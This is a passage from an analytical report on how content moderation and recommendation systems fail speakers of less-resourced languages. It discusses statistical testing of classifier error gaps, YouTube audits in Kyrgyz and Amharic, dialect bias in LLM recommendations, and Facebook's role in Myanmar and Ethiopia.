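| 20 | 11.1 points | 7.9 | 5.6 | 4.0 |

The bootstrap, the usual way to put an interval around such a figure, resamples the data many times and recalculates the gap each time, but it works badly here. The best-to-worst gap can't be negative, so in the researchers' simulations the interval never included zero, even when all the languages were equal. When the true gap was 10 points, intervals that should have contained it 95 percent of the time did so only 64 to 76 percent of the time.

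Researchers can use a permutation test to check whether a gap in error rates between languages is likely to be due to chance. They shuffle the results between languages thousands of times, keeping the number of cases in each language the same, and record the gap each time. If the real gap is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones, chance is an unlikely explanation.

HateCheck fills each template with the names of seven groups. The resulting sentences differ only in the group they name, so they aren't independent evidence. Estimates of the gap expected by chance therefore have to treat all the sentences from a template as one unit. Each language has only about 20 templates for implicit hate, so chance would produce a gap about 1.7 times as large as it would with 140 unrelated sentences. The table compares the observed gaps with those expected by chance.

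| Model and error | Observed gap | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B, implicit hate missed | 68.6 points | 23.5 |
| The same, without Hindi | 54.9 | 20.1 |
| PolyGuard, implicit hate missed | 39.3 | 12.7 |
| The same, without Hindi | 15.1 | 8.4 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, harmless flagged | 11.2 | 11.6 |
| PolyGuard, harmless flagged | 12.3 | 12.6 |

One of Sabadin and colleagues' main conclusions is that PolyGuard both silences Arabic speakers most and protects them poorly. The evidence that it misses more hate in Arabic than in English is strong, because the differences in missed hate are much too large to be luck. The paper also cites PolyGuard's 69.0 percent false positive rate in Arabic, but by the paper's own test, the differences in false positives are about what chance would produce. This is only weak evidence that PolyGuard flags more harmless text in Arabic than in other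 languages.

They also estimated that if most languages have an error rate of 10 percent, a test needs about 200 cases per language to have an 80 percent chance of detecting one language that is 10 points worse. Detecting a language that is 5 points worse takes about 800. These numbers barely change whether the test covers 5 languages or 20, but the test needs that many cases per language for harmless posts, for hateful posts, and for any smaller category that researchers want to compare.

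Finding 200 harmless posts is easy, but at a prevalence of 0.7 percent, finding 200 hateful ones requires labelling about 28,600 random posts in each language. Finding 800 requires about 114,000. HateDay's 20,000 tweets per language would yield 140 hateful ones on average, too few to reliably detect even a 10-point difference.

Sampling more heavily from high-scoring posts reduces the number of posts people must label. Suppose speakers of a language label the 5,000 highest-scoring posts out of 100,000 and find 400 hateful ones. They then label a random 5,000 of the remaining 95,000 and find 15 more. Because they labelled one in 19 of the remaining posts, they multiply 15 by 19 to estimate that those posts include 285 hateful ones. The classifier's top 5,000 posts therefore contain 400 of an estimated 685 hateful posts, a recall of about 58 percent, and the speakers have labelled 10,000 posts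 instead of 100,000.

Most of the uncertainty in the recall estimate comes from those 15 posts. The number could easily have been 9 or 24 by chance, so the true recall could be anywhere from about 46 to 71 percent. To narrow that range, the speakers would have to read more of the low-scoring posts, nearly all of which are harmless.

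## Auditing recommendations and search results by language

Researchers usually test whether a recommender system treats languages differently by imitating users and recording what the platform shows them. Native speakers can check whether a classifier flagged the right posts, but they can't check a recommender system the same way, because it ranks thousands of posts and nobody can say what the correct order would be.

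### How language affects ranking

Platforms infer a user's language partly from the menu language the user chooses, the preferred language the browser sends, and the rough location of the internet connection. All of these can mislead, since an Amharic speaker may leave the menus in English, and a user in Bishkek, the capital of Kyrgyzstan, may speak Kyrgyz or Russian.

According to Escher, Yrysov and colleagues (2026) in *Empire Amplifier*, YouTube's developers have said that its algorithm also uses viewing history. Browser cookies can supply that history even when nobody has logged in. But viewing history is a poor guide in a language with few viewers. Suppose 1,000 children watch a Kyrgyz cartoon, and most of them also speak Russian. Then 300 of them watch the same Russian hit, while 200 others watch 40 different Kyrgyz cartoons, with five children watching each. A system that recommends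 whatever earlier viewers watched next will put the Russian hit first, even for a child who speaks only Kyrgyz and even if nobody programmed a preference for Russian.

Search and recommendation systems can also compare the content of videos, using vectors like the ones classifiers use. If the software represents a language poorly, it may not detect that two Kyrgyz videos are both fairy tales, and it then has to rely more on popularity. Kyrgyz also has a few Cyrillic letters that Russian lacks, which are some of the best evidence that a search is in Kyrgyz, but people often replace them with Russian letters that are easier to reach on a standard keyboard.

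Finally, many platforms lower the rank of posts that they consider harmful, which works only if a classifier can read them.

### When the harm penalty fails

Suppose a platform ranks posts with this formula:

score = predicted engagement − 0.5 × estimated harm

Both inputs run from 0 to 1. The table applies the formula to a harmful post and a harmless one.

| Post | Predicted engagement | Estimated harm | Score |
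|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, in a language the classifier reads well | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| The same post, in a language it can't read | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.575 |
| Harmless | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.39 |

In the first case, the harmless post ranks higher, as the platform intended. In the second, the harmful post moves above it because the penalty has nearly disappeared. Any harm estimate below 0.42 would have the same result, so even a partial classifier failure can reverse the ranking.

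A heavier penalty wouldn't help much. To put the harmless post back on top, the platform would have to raise the penalty's weight from 0.5 to about 6.7. A harmless English post with an estimated harm of 0.10 would then lose 0.67 points, which is more than most posts score before the penalty. The platform needs a better harm estimate in that language, which it can't get by changing the formula.

The opposite error makes harmless speech harder to find. If the classifier misclassifies ordinary dialect as abuse and gives the harmless post 0.50, the post's score falls from 0.39 to 0.15.

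Real systems use far more signals. YouTube has listed clicks, watch time, surveys, shares, likes and dislikes, and has said these signals "can be overruled by our commitment to meeting our responsibility" to users and society. A platform can't tell when to overrule these signals in a language its classifiers can't process. Critics have linked failures of this kind to violence in Myanmar and Ethiopia.

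### How a sock-puppet audit works

In a sock-puppet audit, researchers run artificial accounts or browsers and record what a platform shows them. Escher and colleagues followed the usual steps in their audit of YouTube in Kyrgyzstan.

1. **Choose the users to imitate.** The researchers wanted to compare children who watch Kyrgyz videos with children who watch Russian ones, and both with adults.
2. **Start with a clean browser.** Each bot ran in its own copy of Firefox with Kyrgyz as the preferred language, on a machine physically in Kyrgyzstan. The researchers used each bot only once so that no history carried over.
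3. **Build a viewing history.** For the browsing tests, a bot watched ten videos typical of its imaginary user, in random order and for about five minutes each.
4. **Act and record.** The bot opened the homepage, searched or browsed, and saved the videos that YouTube offered.
5. **Label the results.** Two students from a university in Bishkek watched for Kyrgyz, Russian, English and other languages in each of 10,741 different videos, and a third settled disagreements.
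6. **Repeat and compare.** One session may be a fluke, so the researchers ran dozens or hundreds for each kind of user.

The fifth step is the hardest to automate in a low-resource language. The researchers found no public model that could transcribe Kyrgyz speech, and the available text tools couldn't label a title as containing two languages. Titles were also unreliable because YouTube had automatically translated the titles of some popular English videos into Russian. Paying students to label the videos was affordable. At 9 cents per label, labeling every video twice cost about $1,900.

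Bots let researchers change one thing at a time without collecting data on real children, but they imitate children poorly. These bots picked recommendations at random, while a child returns to favourites and skips boring videos. They also used YouTube's website, while families in Kyrgyzstan often watch on phones and smart TVs.

The main alternative is to ask real users. In 2021 Mozilla, the non-profit organisation behind Firefox, used a browser plug-in to collect reports from volunteers about YouTube videos they regretted watching. It concluded that "Non-English speakers are hit the hardest" (quoted in *I Searched for a Religious Song in Amharic and Got Sexual Content*, Nigatu and Raji, 2024). This was early evidence that recommendations might be worse outside English. But people who install such a tool aren't typical users, and they may regret a video that breaks no rule. Such a study can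 also show that a problem exists without showing which signal caused it.

### YouTube in Kyrgyzstan

Kyrgyzstan was part of the Soviet Union until 1991, and Russian is still an official language. The audit grew out of about eight months of fieldwork with 15 Kyrgyz families in Bishkek. Many of the 46 children spoke only Russian, even when adults addressed them in Kyrgyz. The researchers saw children watch 74 YouTube videos, 70 of which were in Russian. Parents blamed YouTube, and some said children in Kyrgyz-speaking villages had picked up Russian from it.

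The paper reports most of its results as odds ratios. The odds of a video being in Kyrgyz are the share of videos in Kyrgyz divided by the share that aren't. An odds ratio of 1 means the two odds being compared are equal. A ratio of 0.33 would reduce a share of 50 percent to about 25 percent.

| Test | What is compared | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Homepage in Bishkek, new user | Russian with Kyrgyz | 1.00 (0.86–1.15) |
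| Homepage in Kochkor, new user | Russian with Kyrgyz | 1.15 (1.00–1.32) |
| Search terms spelled the same in both languages | Russian with Kyrgyz | 4.81 (3.53–6.56) |
| Children's search terms compared with adults' | Russian results | 1.51 (1.37–1.68) |
| Children's search terms compared with adults' | Kyrgyz results | 0.12 (0.07–0.20) |
| "Kyrgyz child" browsing, last step | English with Kyrgyz | 1.75 (1.14–2.69) |
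| "Kyrgyz child" browsing, last step | Wordless with Kyrgyz | 1.60 (1.04–2.47) |
| "Kyrgyz child" browsing, last step compared with first | Kyrgyz recommendations | 0.33 (0.21–0.53) |

The researchers opened the YouTube homepage 232 times each in Bishkek and in Kochkor, a village in a region where 99.2 percent of people are ethnically Kyrgyz and almost nobody speaks Russian as a first language. They recorded the top six videos each time. New users in Bishkek got about as many Russian videos as Kyrgyz ones. Those in Kochkor got slightly more Russian videos than Kyrgyz ones, but that difference could be due to chance, and the researchers found no clear difference between the two places.

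Neither a browser set to Kyrgyz nor a location in a Kyrgyz-speaking village was enough to produce a mostly Kyrgyz homepage. YouTube may not have detected that the bots were in a village, since internet providers can route rural traffic through a city, but a child in Kochkor would be affected in the same way.

The researchers took popular YouTube searches in Kyrgyzstan from Google Trends in May 2023. They tested 59 from the children's interests category and 85 others. They ran each search in its original form, in Russian and in Kyrgyz, and recorded the top ten results. Most of the original children's searches were in Russian, and so were most of their results.

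Searches for words found only in Kyrgyz worked fairly well, returning more videos in Kyrgyz than in any other language. But for 52 terms that look the same in Kyrgyz and Russian, such as "Minecraft" and "Harry Potter" in Cyrillic letters, the odds of a Russian result were nearly five times those of a Kyrgyz one. Children often search for names like these, and a Kyrgyz-speaking child has no obvious way to type them that would show which language they want.

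The comparison between children's and adults' search terms is less convincing because the two lists differ in subject as well as age group. The adult list includes "Kyrgyz film" and "songs in Kyrgyz", while the children's list includes "Russian fairy tales" and several searches for *Masha and the Bear*, a Russian cartoon. A search for Russian fairy tales is likely to find Russian videos even when someone types it in Kyrgyz.

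The size of the reported drop in Kyrgyz results is also hard to explain. If 40 percent of results for adults were in Kyrgyz, an odds ratio of 0.12 would mean about 7 percent for children, a drop of 33 points. The reported increases in Russian and English results could account for at most about 16 of those points. Children's searches probably return fewer Kyrgyz videos, but the difference may be smaller than reported.

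In the browsing test, bots posing as four kinds of user each watched ten videos, then took eight steps through the site, at each step either choosing a recommendation or returning to the homepage. Each kind of user had between 41 and 47 sessions. Bots that had watched Russian children's videos continued to get mostly Russian recommendations, and those that had watched Kyrgyz videos for adults continued to get mostly Kyrgyz ones.

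The bots that had watched Kyrgyz cartoons started with more Kyrgyz recommendations than any other kind. By the eighth step, English videos and wordless videos each outnumbered Kyrgyz ones. The bots' random choices probably contributed to this, because a child who wanted Kyrgyz cartoons would have kept choosing them. But the other bots also chose at random, and their recommendations stayed in the language they started with.

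The paper concludes that children encounter more Russian than Kyrgyz even after showing a clear preference for Kyrgyz. The browsing results support the narrower conclusion that YouTube stopped favouring Kyrgyz. At the last step, English or wordless videos significantly outnumbered Kyrgyz ones, but the paper reports no such result for Russian. Parents who worry about Russian may therefore draw a different lesson from the test than parents who worry about Kyrgyz.

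Escher and colleagues also found that these bots got fewer Kyrgyz recommendations than new users did. This result is surprising, but it compares recommendations the bots got while browsing with the homepage new users saw before browsing. A fairer comparison would send new users through the same eight steps.

The intervals in the table are probably also too narrow, because the statistical model, as the paper describes it, treats recommendations as independent even though many came from the same session. This hardly matters for a ratio of 4.81, but it could matter for the English and wordless results at the last step, where the intervals come close to 1.

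Of the 10,741 videos, 4,424, or about 41 percent, contained Russian. The researchers deliberately ran many searches in Russian, so this isn't the share a typical child would see. The students who labelled the videos identified someone as looking ethnically Kyrgyz in only 2.7 percent of the Russian-language ones, so most of these were not made by Kyrgyz creators working in Russian.

YouTube did not respond to requests for comment on the study, according to WIRED's *This Indigenous Language Survived Russian Occupation. Can It Survive YouTube?*

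### Too few Kyrgyz videos, or poor ranking?

Escher and colleagues reject the explanation that YouTube had too few Kyrgyz cartoons to recommend. Two channels, one run by a state broadcaster and one by UNICEF, had more than 1,300 hours of children's videos in Kyrgyz, enough for a child to watch an hour a day for more than three and a half years. Those channels supplied only a fifth of the Kyrgyz children's videos in the study. D Billions, a children's group from Bishkek with one of the most-viewed channels in the world, has a separate Kyrgyz channel with over 600 videos.

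This shows that YouTube had not run out of Kyrgyz videos, but supply could still have had a subtler effect. There are many more children's videos in Russian, made for a much larger audience, so the most popular video on almost any subject is likely to be in Russian. A system that ranked by popularity would favour Russian even with thousands of hours of Kyrgyz video available.

The researchers also argue that recommendations based on supply would be mostly in English, because English is the most common language on YouTube. That would follow if YouTube drew from its whole catalogue regardless of location. A system based on what people in Kyrgyzstan watch would favour Russian there without having to favour it elsewhere. English did overtake Kyrgyz in the browsing test. The researchers themselves list the number of videos in each language and popularity measures as possible causes.

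The strongest evidence against a simple shortage is that YouTube kept recommending Kyrgyz videos to the adult bots for all eight steps. YouTube can therefore detect an interest in Kyrgyz and recommend videos to match, so something about children's videos must be different. Perhaps children who watch Kyrgyz cartoons often go on to English songs or wordless animations, which very young children can enjoy in any language, and YouTube's system learned this pattern. The audit has no data on real viewers, so it can't test this explanation.

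Measuring supply separately from ranking would help. *One Platform, Four Languages* (McGrady, Zheng and Zuckerman, 2025) used random samples of YouTube videos in English, Spanish, Hindi and Russian. A similar sample of children's videos in Kyrgyz and Russian would show how many exist in each language and how many views they get. Researchers could then pair Kyrgyz and Russian cartoons with similar subjects, ages and numbers of views. If YouTube still recommended the Russian ones more often, popularity and supply couldn't explain the gap.

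If ranking is the main problem, uploading more Kyrgyz cartoons to YouTube may change little. An app that offers only Kyrgyz videos avoids that problem. The mobile operator Beeline launched an online children's cinema in Kyrgyz in November 2026, according to Kabar's *Beeline NURKIDS* (2026), but it is unclear whether children will choose it over YouTube.

Automatic translation could change the supply too. If a platform dubbed popular English cartoons into Russian but not Kyrgyz, Kyrgyz videos would face even more competition. Dubbing them into Kyrgyz would have the opposite effect, although it might also take viewers from makers of original Kyrgyz videos. Escher and colleagues noticed that some titles were already being translated, but their audit didn't measure how translation or dubbing changed the recommendations.

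YouTube is only one influence on the language children speak. Of about 147,000 children who started school in Kyrgyzstan in one recent year, 40 percent entered Russian-language classes. Azattyk's *Балдар орусча сүйлөп, эне тилин унута баштады* ("Children have begun speaking Russian and forgetting their mother tongue") reports that demand for Russian schools remains high in the cities. The fieldwork found that some middle-class parents speak mostly Russian to their children. In these families, YouTube may reinforce a change that started at home.

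The results also do not necessarily apply to other former colonies. When the researchers repeated the audit in Algeria, YouTube mostly recommended recitations of the Quran, although they had expected it to favour French.

### What Kyrgyz families can do

Some families had tried to change the recommendations. One blocked popular Russian video makers, hoping to get more Kyrgyz videos, but the children ended up watching almost entirely in English. Others hid phones on top of refrigerators or set time limits, but these measures were hard to keep up in households where one or both parents worked abroad.

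Sharing a device worked better in the audit. To imitate a parent handing over a phone, a bot watched ten videos for adults, waited five minutes and then watched ten for children. When the adult videos were in Kyrgyz, the simulated child got more Kyrgyz recommendations at all eight steps than one with a separate device, even if the child watched Russian cartoons. When both watched Kyrgyz videos, Kyrgyz recommendations remained more common than Russian or English ones throughout.

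Some of that advantage may come from a longer watch history, since the shared device had played 20 videos. The researchers could have checked this by testing a child who watched 20 Kyrgyz cartoons alone. A longer history wouldn't explain why sharing also helped children who watched Russian videos, since their own viewing gave YouTube no reason to recommend Kyrgyz.

Many of the videos most often recommended on the shared Kyrgyz devices were films. The researchers suggest that films appeal to both children and adults, because both groups often search for "film". Parents might still prefer a feed made for a six-year-old. Sharing a phone also stops helping once a child gets their own.

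Parents can translate a child's search into Kyrgyz before typing it. The search tests support this, at least for words that differ between the languages. The researchers also recommend sharing playlists of Kyrgyz videos. They didn't test playlists, but a child who watches only the videos in a playlist doesn't depend on the recommendations.

Parents therefore have to correct YouTube's ranking by hand. Escher and colleagues propose that YouTube let users filter recommendations by language, and that it use location to favour Kyrgyz when a search term could be Kyrgyz or Russian. Using location would suit Kochkor better than Bishkek, where nearly a quarter of people were native Russian speakers in the 2009 census. A language filter would let each family decide, but it would depend on YouTube identifying each video's language correctly.

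### Ordinary Amharic searches on YouTube

Most of the unwanted videos in the Kyrgyz study were harmless. Nigatu and Raji studied what happens when search and recommendation also spread videos that break a platform's rules. They interviewed 15 Amharic-speaking women, then collected 9,313 videos from YouTube searches and 3,336 from recommendations between December 2022 and April 2023.

The women relied on YouTube for lectures, news, music and sermons, but many found it much harder to search in Amharic than in English. Some said they had to know the exact title and spelling, and one said that even a missing space could spoil the results. Amharic has its own script, Ge'ez, and people who write it in Latin letters spell the same word in many ways. All but one of the women had searched in an Ethiopian language and gotten videos in unrelated languages, such as Spanish, Russian or Hindi.

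Several had also come across sexual videos while searching for films, music or Ethiopian artists, and one while searching for a religious song just before praying. Two said YouTube had suggested sexual videos to watch after ordinary Amharic programmes, including talk shows.

The researchers ran 61 harmless queries in Ge'ez and Latin letters and collected up to 50 results for each. They repeated the searches for Ethiopia and four countries where many Ethiopians live.

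| Script | Queries that returned sexual videos | Most in one set of 50 results | Query with the most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latin letters | 19 of 31 | 10 | "Doctor" |
| Ge'ez | 17 of about 30 | 12 | The name of a children's show |

Some of these videos ranked high. One was the fifth result for "Doctor" in Ge'ez, below a medical channel run by Ethiopian doctors and three other ordinary results.

The channels that posted sexually explicit Amharic content used several tricks that work only if a platform's systems process Amharic poorly. Some put explicit Amharic text on a thumbnail beside an ordinary photograph of a woman. Others played explicit Amharic audio over harmless footage, such as a guide to making a website, or wrote an innocent description in English and an explicit one in Amharic. Some spelled sexual words with a mix of Ge'ez and Latin letters. They also added the names of celebrities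 and TV shows so that their videos would appear in popular searches, and many called themselves "Dr." YouTube had verified 34 of the 131 channels that the researchers identified.

A system that checked only the pictures and the English text would detect little wrong with most of these videos. This is the same failure as in the scoring example, where a post keeps its predicted engagement but loses its penalty. But the researchers couldn't see YouTube's harm estimates, so they can't show that this is why the videos ranked well. YouTube's reviewers may also have seen some of the videos and left them up.

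The recommendations came from a separate test. The researchers opened each sexual video that the searches had found and recorded what YouTube suggested next.

| Location | Recommendations that were sexual videos |
|---|---|
| Ethiopia | 45.2% |
| United Kingdom | 38.3% |
| United Arab Emirates | 35.5% |
| United States | 18.7% |
| Saudi Arabia | 15.8% |

These figures show that YouTube could easily recommend more such videos to someone who opened one, perhaps by mistake. They don't measure how often it recommends sexual videos to people watching ordinary Amharic programmes, because the researchers didn't start from such programmes. The category is also broad, covering recordings of sexual violence, scenes cut from films, videos of animals mating and educational videos with explicit thumbnails.

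The searches weren't a random sample. After the first results, Nigatu and Raji added harmless tags they had found on sexual videos, which made later searches more likely to find more of them. This is a sensible way to study how such channels attract viewers, but it can't measure how common the channels are, as Nigatu and Raji acknowledge. They also made no comparison with English. The only author who speaks Amharic labelled all the videos.

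YouTube's own figures don't fill this gap. The company said that 9 or 10 of every 10,000 views in the second quarter of 2023 were of videos that broke its rules, but it didn't say which languages it had checked. Like Meta's global precision figure, this one could hide a serious problem in a language with few views.

Repeating the study with the same preselected queries in Amharic, English and a language such as Swahili would show how much of the problem is specific to Amharic and whether YouTube has improved since 2023.

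### Recommendations from language models

People can now ask a language model for recommendations instead of scrolling through a feed. The model can identify the user's language from their message rather than from settings. But it may also infer what they want from how they write.

Venkateswaran, Ang and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Linguistic Biases in LLM-Based Recommendations*, tested for linguistic bias in restaurant and shopping recommendations. For restaurants, they asked six open models to pick the best 20 from a list of 100 Indian and 100 American restaurants, with requests in Southern American English, Indian English and a mixture of Hindi and English. The prompts included only the restaurants' names and gave no information about the user apart from the language of the request. The researchers drew new lists for each request so that a few unusual names wouldn't determine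 the result.

The table shows how many more Indian restaurants some of the models chose, on average, than when the request was in Southern American English.

| Model | Indian English | Hindi-English |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | +3.8 | +5.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +2.1 | +2.5 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | +3.1 | No significant difference |

Asking the larger Llama model in mixed Hindi and English therefore changed nearly six of its 20 recommendations. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b showed no significant differences, but the smaller gpt-oss-20b chose fewer Indian restaurants for Hindi-English requests than for American ones. The researchers suggest that stronger reasoning helps the gpt-oss models recognize that the requests mean the same thing. They also discarded any list that didn't contain exactly 20 names, and the reported statistics suggest that this left far fewer usable answers from these models, which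 would make real differences harder to detect.

Someone who writes in Hindi and English may well want Indian food, so recommending it will sometimes be welcome. But the person didn't ask for Indian food and can't know that the same request in another dialect would have produced a different list.

It is less clear which dialect caused the difference. The test has no requests in neutral English, so the gap could come from Southern English pushing the models towards American food, Indian English pushing them towards Indian food, or both. The wording of the requests also differs. One of the Southern requests asks for "down-home restaurants", a phrase that suggests American cooking, while the Indian English version asks for "proper good restaurants". A model that chose more American places for the first may have interpreted the request correctly.

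The differences in shopping recommendations are harder to justify. Users asked for 20 things to buy at the American supermarket chain Walmart, and no version of the request suggested a type of product. When the request mixed Hindi and English, Llama 3.1 70B recommended more sports, home, clothing and exercise products and fewer beauty and personal care products. There is no obvious reason why someone who writes in Hindi and English should need more sports equipment. The other models showed different patterns, so a company couldn't correct all the models with one rule.

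These are older models, and the researchers tested them without any record of what a user had liked before. A shop or video platform would usually have that record, though it would have the least on new users, and the record might outweigh the dialect of a single request. A company could test its own system by writing the same request in several dialects, having native speakers check the wording for hints like "down-home", and comparing the lists that each version returns.

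## Tracing the harm to speakers

To show that a moderation error harmed someone, an investigator has to find out what a user posted, what the platform did with it, who saw the post or lost access to it, and what happened next. To blame the error on a language gap, the investigator also has to show that a system or reviewer able to read the post would probably have acted differently. Posts and a platform's replies often survive as screenshots, but finding out who viewed a post is much harder, and people who commit violence seldom explain what they had been reading.

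### Myanmar before 2018

In August 2017 Myanmar's security forces began killing and raping members of the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, and burning their villages. More than 700,000 fled to Bangladesh. For years before that, the military and Buddhist nationalist groups had used Facebook to spread hatred of the Rohingya, in a country where people commonly said that Facebook was the internet.

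Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022) quotes UN investigators' account of a Facebook post that called a human rights defender a "national traitor" for supposedly cooperating with them. Users shared the post more than 1,000 times, and some commenters called for the person's death. The investigators reported it four times, and each time Facebook replied that the post broke no rule. Facebook removed it several weeks later, after the investigators reached a contact at the company. Months later, they found at least 16 reposts.

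The post, Facebook's replies and a large audience are all on record here. The documented harm goes no further than death threats, as the account describes no attack on the defender. That language played a role is an inference. Anyone fluent in Burmese would have understood the comments, but a reviewer who saw the post without them might have thought it less dangerous. The *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018), which Facebook commissioned from the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), reports that some people in Myanmar wanted reviewers to see whole comment threads.

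Facebook had too few people who could read Burmese. TIME reported that in mid-2014 it had one Burmese-speaking moderator, in Dublin, for about 1.2 million users in Myanmar. A book that Amnesty International cites puts the number at five in April 2018, or one for every 3.6 million users. But that June, Facebook told US legislators it had added "dozens more" reviewers over two years. In *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar*, Warofka (2018), a policy manager at Facebook, put the number at 99 by November.

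Most people in Myanmar typed with Zawgyi, a local way of encoding Burmese letters, instead of Unicode, the international standard. The two store the same word as different codes, so software built for one misreads the other. Warofka wrote that this made harmful posts harder to report and to detect automatically.

Facebook's detection of hate speech in Myanmar improved. In the third quarter of 2018 the company acted on about 64,000 pieces of content there for hate speech, and its own systems had found 63 percent of them, up from 13 percent in the last quarter of 2017. That percentage leaves out hateful posts that neither the software nor any user reported, so it doesn't measure recall. Four years later the campaign group Global Witness claimed that Meta was still failing to detect calls to violence against the Rohingya, according to The Diplomat's *Meta Should Pay Reparations to Rohingya Refugees,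 Rights Group Says* (2022).

Investigators disagree more about how far the posts led to violence. The UN mission called the link between hate speech and real-world violence "more than circumstantial". BSR wrote that the relationship was "not fully understood" and warned against overestimating Facebook's part in it. Facebook paid for BSR's assessment, but BSR kept editorial control. Establishing what violations had taken place was outside the assessment's scope. Opinio Juris' *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018) criticized the assessment for sidestepping the difficult questions the UN mission had raised.

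The strongest case for a direct link is from July 2014, when a viral post falsely blamed two Muslim men for a rape in Mandalay. Deadly riots followed, and the authorities temporarily blocked Facebook. But a Burmese-speaking reviewer could have understood the post without knowing it was false.

The evidence on the 2017 violence in Myanmar is about a general climate of hatred. Amnesty International cites a study of the Rwandan genocide, which found that killings were 65 to 77 percent higher in villages that could receive a radio station's propaganda. Amnesty offers no similar comparison of places in Myanmar with more and less exposure to Facebook. Its evidence makes it likely that Facebook helped prepare people to accept the violence, but can't show how many attacks better moderation would have prevented.

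### The killing of Meareg Amare

The war in northern Ethiopia, fought mainly between the federal government and forces from the Tigray region, began in November 2020 and killed up to 600,000 civilians by one estimate. Amnesty International's *A Death Sentence for My Father* (2023) examines Facebook's part in it. The title refers to Meareg Amare, a Tigrayan chemistry professor in the city of Bahir Dar, whose son Abrham has sued Meta in Kenya.

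| Date in 2021 | What happened | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 9 October | A page with more than 50,000 followers posted Meareg's photograph and accused him of "abuses" | Screenshot |
| 10 October | The page named his neighbourhood and accused him of helping in massacres | News reports on the lawsuit |
| From 14 October | Abrham reported the posts repeatedly | Abrham's account |
| 3 November | A group of men followed Meareg home and shot him | Family, lawyers and news reports |
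| 11 November | Facebook replied to Abrham for the first time | Abrham's account |

Facebook therefore had 20 days to act between Abrham's first report and the killing. The posts plausibly helped cause the killing, especially since one of them identified Meareg's neighbourhood, but the evidence that they influenced the attackers is second-hand and inconclusive. Neighbours told Abrham that the attackers kept referring to the Facebook post. Police told Meareg's widow that the attackers had called him "junta", an insult that commenters had also used. However, "junta" was a common insult for Tigrayans during the war, so the men could have learned it elsewhere.

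Abrham had already found and reported the posts, so a missing classifier can't fully explain why they stayed up. A shortage of reviewers might explain it, since Sama, which moderated Ethiopian posts for Meta, employed about 25 people to cover Amharic, Tigrinya and Oromo in a country of 117 million. Without Facebook's records of Abrham's reports, outsiders can't tell whether a reviewer misjudged the reports or nobody opened them in time.

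The case of Itsay Assefa, a Tigrayan businessman, is harder to trace. In December 2020 several Facebook pages accused him of supporting an Oromo armed group. One post listed him with eight other people and asked readers to pass the information to the security services. Militiamen killed him and his son Dawit in late 2022, and relatives said the attackers repeated the accusations from Facebook. The killings came nearly two years after the post, so the rumours had time to spread in other ways.

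That post would also have been difficult to moderate. It contained accusations, names and occupations, but no explicit call to attack anyone. A classifier trained to find abusive language could easily have missed it, and so could a fluent reviewer who didn't know what such an accusation could lead to in that part of Ethiopia.

### Language gaps among other causes

Facebook staff knew about the company's language gaps in Ethiopia. Internal documents from 2020, which Amnesty International cites from news reports, describe inadequate moderation in Amharic and language barriers that stopped users from reporting posts. In 2021 the company rated the risk of violence in Ethiopia as "dire" and its capacity to deal with violent content there as zero out of three. Moderators also had trouble getting new insults added to the rules, and Taye, who moderated Ethiopian posts at Sama, said it could take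 months to get an answer.

Ranking was a separate problem that more Amharic speakers wouldn't have solved. From December 2017, Facebook ranked posts partly by "meaningful social interactions", a metric that rewarded comments and other responses, which angry posts tend to attract. According to one internal document, the company wouldn't launch certain safety measures if they seriously reduced this metric, and Ethiopia was one of the countries where it planned to try those measures temporarily.

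In an earlier episode in Myanmar, Facebook released "flower speech" stickers for users to post under hateful content in protest. According to an activist who promoted them, the ranking algorithm counted each sticker as a sign that people were enjoying a post and showed that post to more people.

Language gaps also affect ranking, because a platform can't demote hateful posts in languages its classifiers can't process. Haugen, who leaked the documents, made this argument to Congress and gave Ethiopia as an example. But the documents describe how ranking worked in general, not how many more people saw the posts about Meareg or Itsay because of it.

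Some harmful posts probably stayed up because of policy. In July 2021 Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, called Tigrayan forces "weeds" and a "cancer" on Facebook. Users shared the post more than 8,000 times, and it was still visible in October 2023. Meta could very likely have had such a prominent post translated. The company may have decided that a politician could legitimately say this about an enemy army, even though many readers could take it to mean Tigrayans in general.

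Meta was also warned repeatedly. Activists from Myanmar travelled to its California headquarters more than once before 2017 and told staff that the company risked contributing to genocide. In June 2020, months before the war in Ethiopia, digital-rights groups asked Meta to stop promoting posts that incited violence there and to study its effect on human rights. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews some of its moderation decisions, later recommended an independent study. Meta replied in January 2022 that it would "assess the feasibility", but Amnesty International found no sign of a study by October 2023.

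Finally, armed groups and soldiers did the killing, and the conflicts had causes that no moderation system could remove. One person in Myanmar told BSR, "Facebook isn't the problem; the context is the problem." That understates the responsibility of Facebook, which rejected four reports of the same post, but better moderation would not have stopped an army that had already decided to attack.

Language coverage probably mattered most when someone reported an obvious threat in time and Facebook left it up. It mattered less for the false rape story, which needed fact-checking, and for the prime minister's post.

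Meta disputes the findings on Ethiopia but declined to discuss them in detail because of the lawsuit. In September 2023 it told Amnesty International that it could review posts in Amharic, Oromo, Somali and Tigrinya, had hired more Ethiopians and had invested in automatic detection in 2021. Meta's list leaves out about 80 other languages spoken in the country. The company told the BBC that it was still improving its work in widely spoken Ethiopian languages, according to Africanews' *Facebook's algorithms supercharged hate speech in Ethiopia's Tigray conflict* (2023). On Myanmar, Meta said it had invested significantly since 2017 but again cited lawsuits when asked about earlier years.

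### Scams and false news

More recent cases usually have weaker evidence of harm. One example is the Thai-English Facebook post described earlier, which recruited for an illicit business. A screenshot in Fulcrum documents the post itself. Sriyai argues that filters couldn't process the mix of languages and that such posts help scam operations grow. Both are reasonable inferences, but the article doesn't report how many people saw the post, whether Facebook later removed it, or whether anyone took the job and defrauded people.

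In Ethiopia, false claims that the country's troops had seized Eritrea's Red Sea port spread widely on Facebook before fact-checkers debunked them, according to Chamisa. He gives no view counts and doesn't describe how readers responded. Better coverage of Amharic could have helped only indirectly, by bringing the posts to fact-checkers sooner, because understanding the language isn't enough to verify troop movements. Some fact-checkers told Poynter, an American journalism institute, that they spent hours tracking Amharic posts by hand during periods of political tension.

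### Arabic and Hebrew posts

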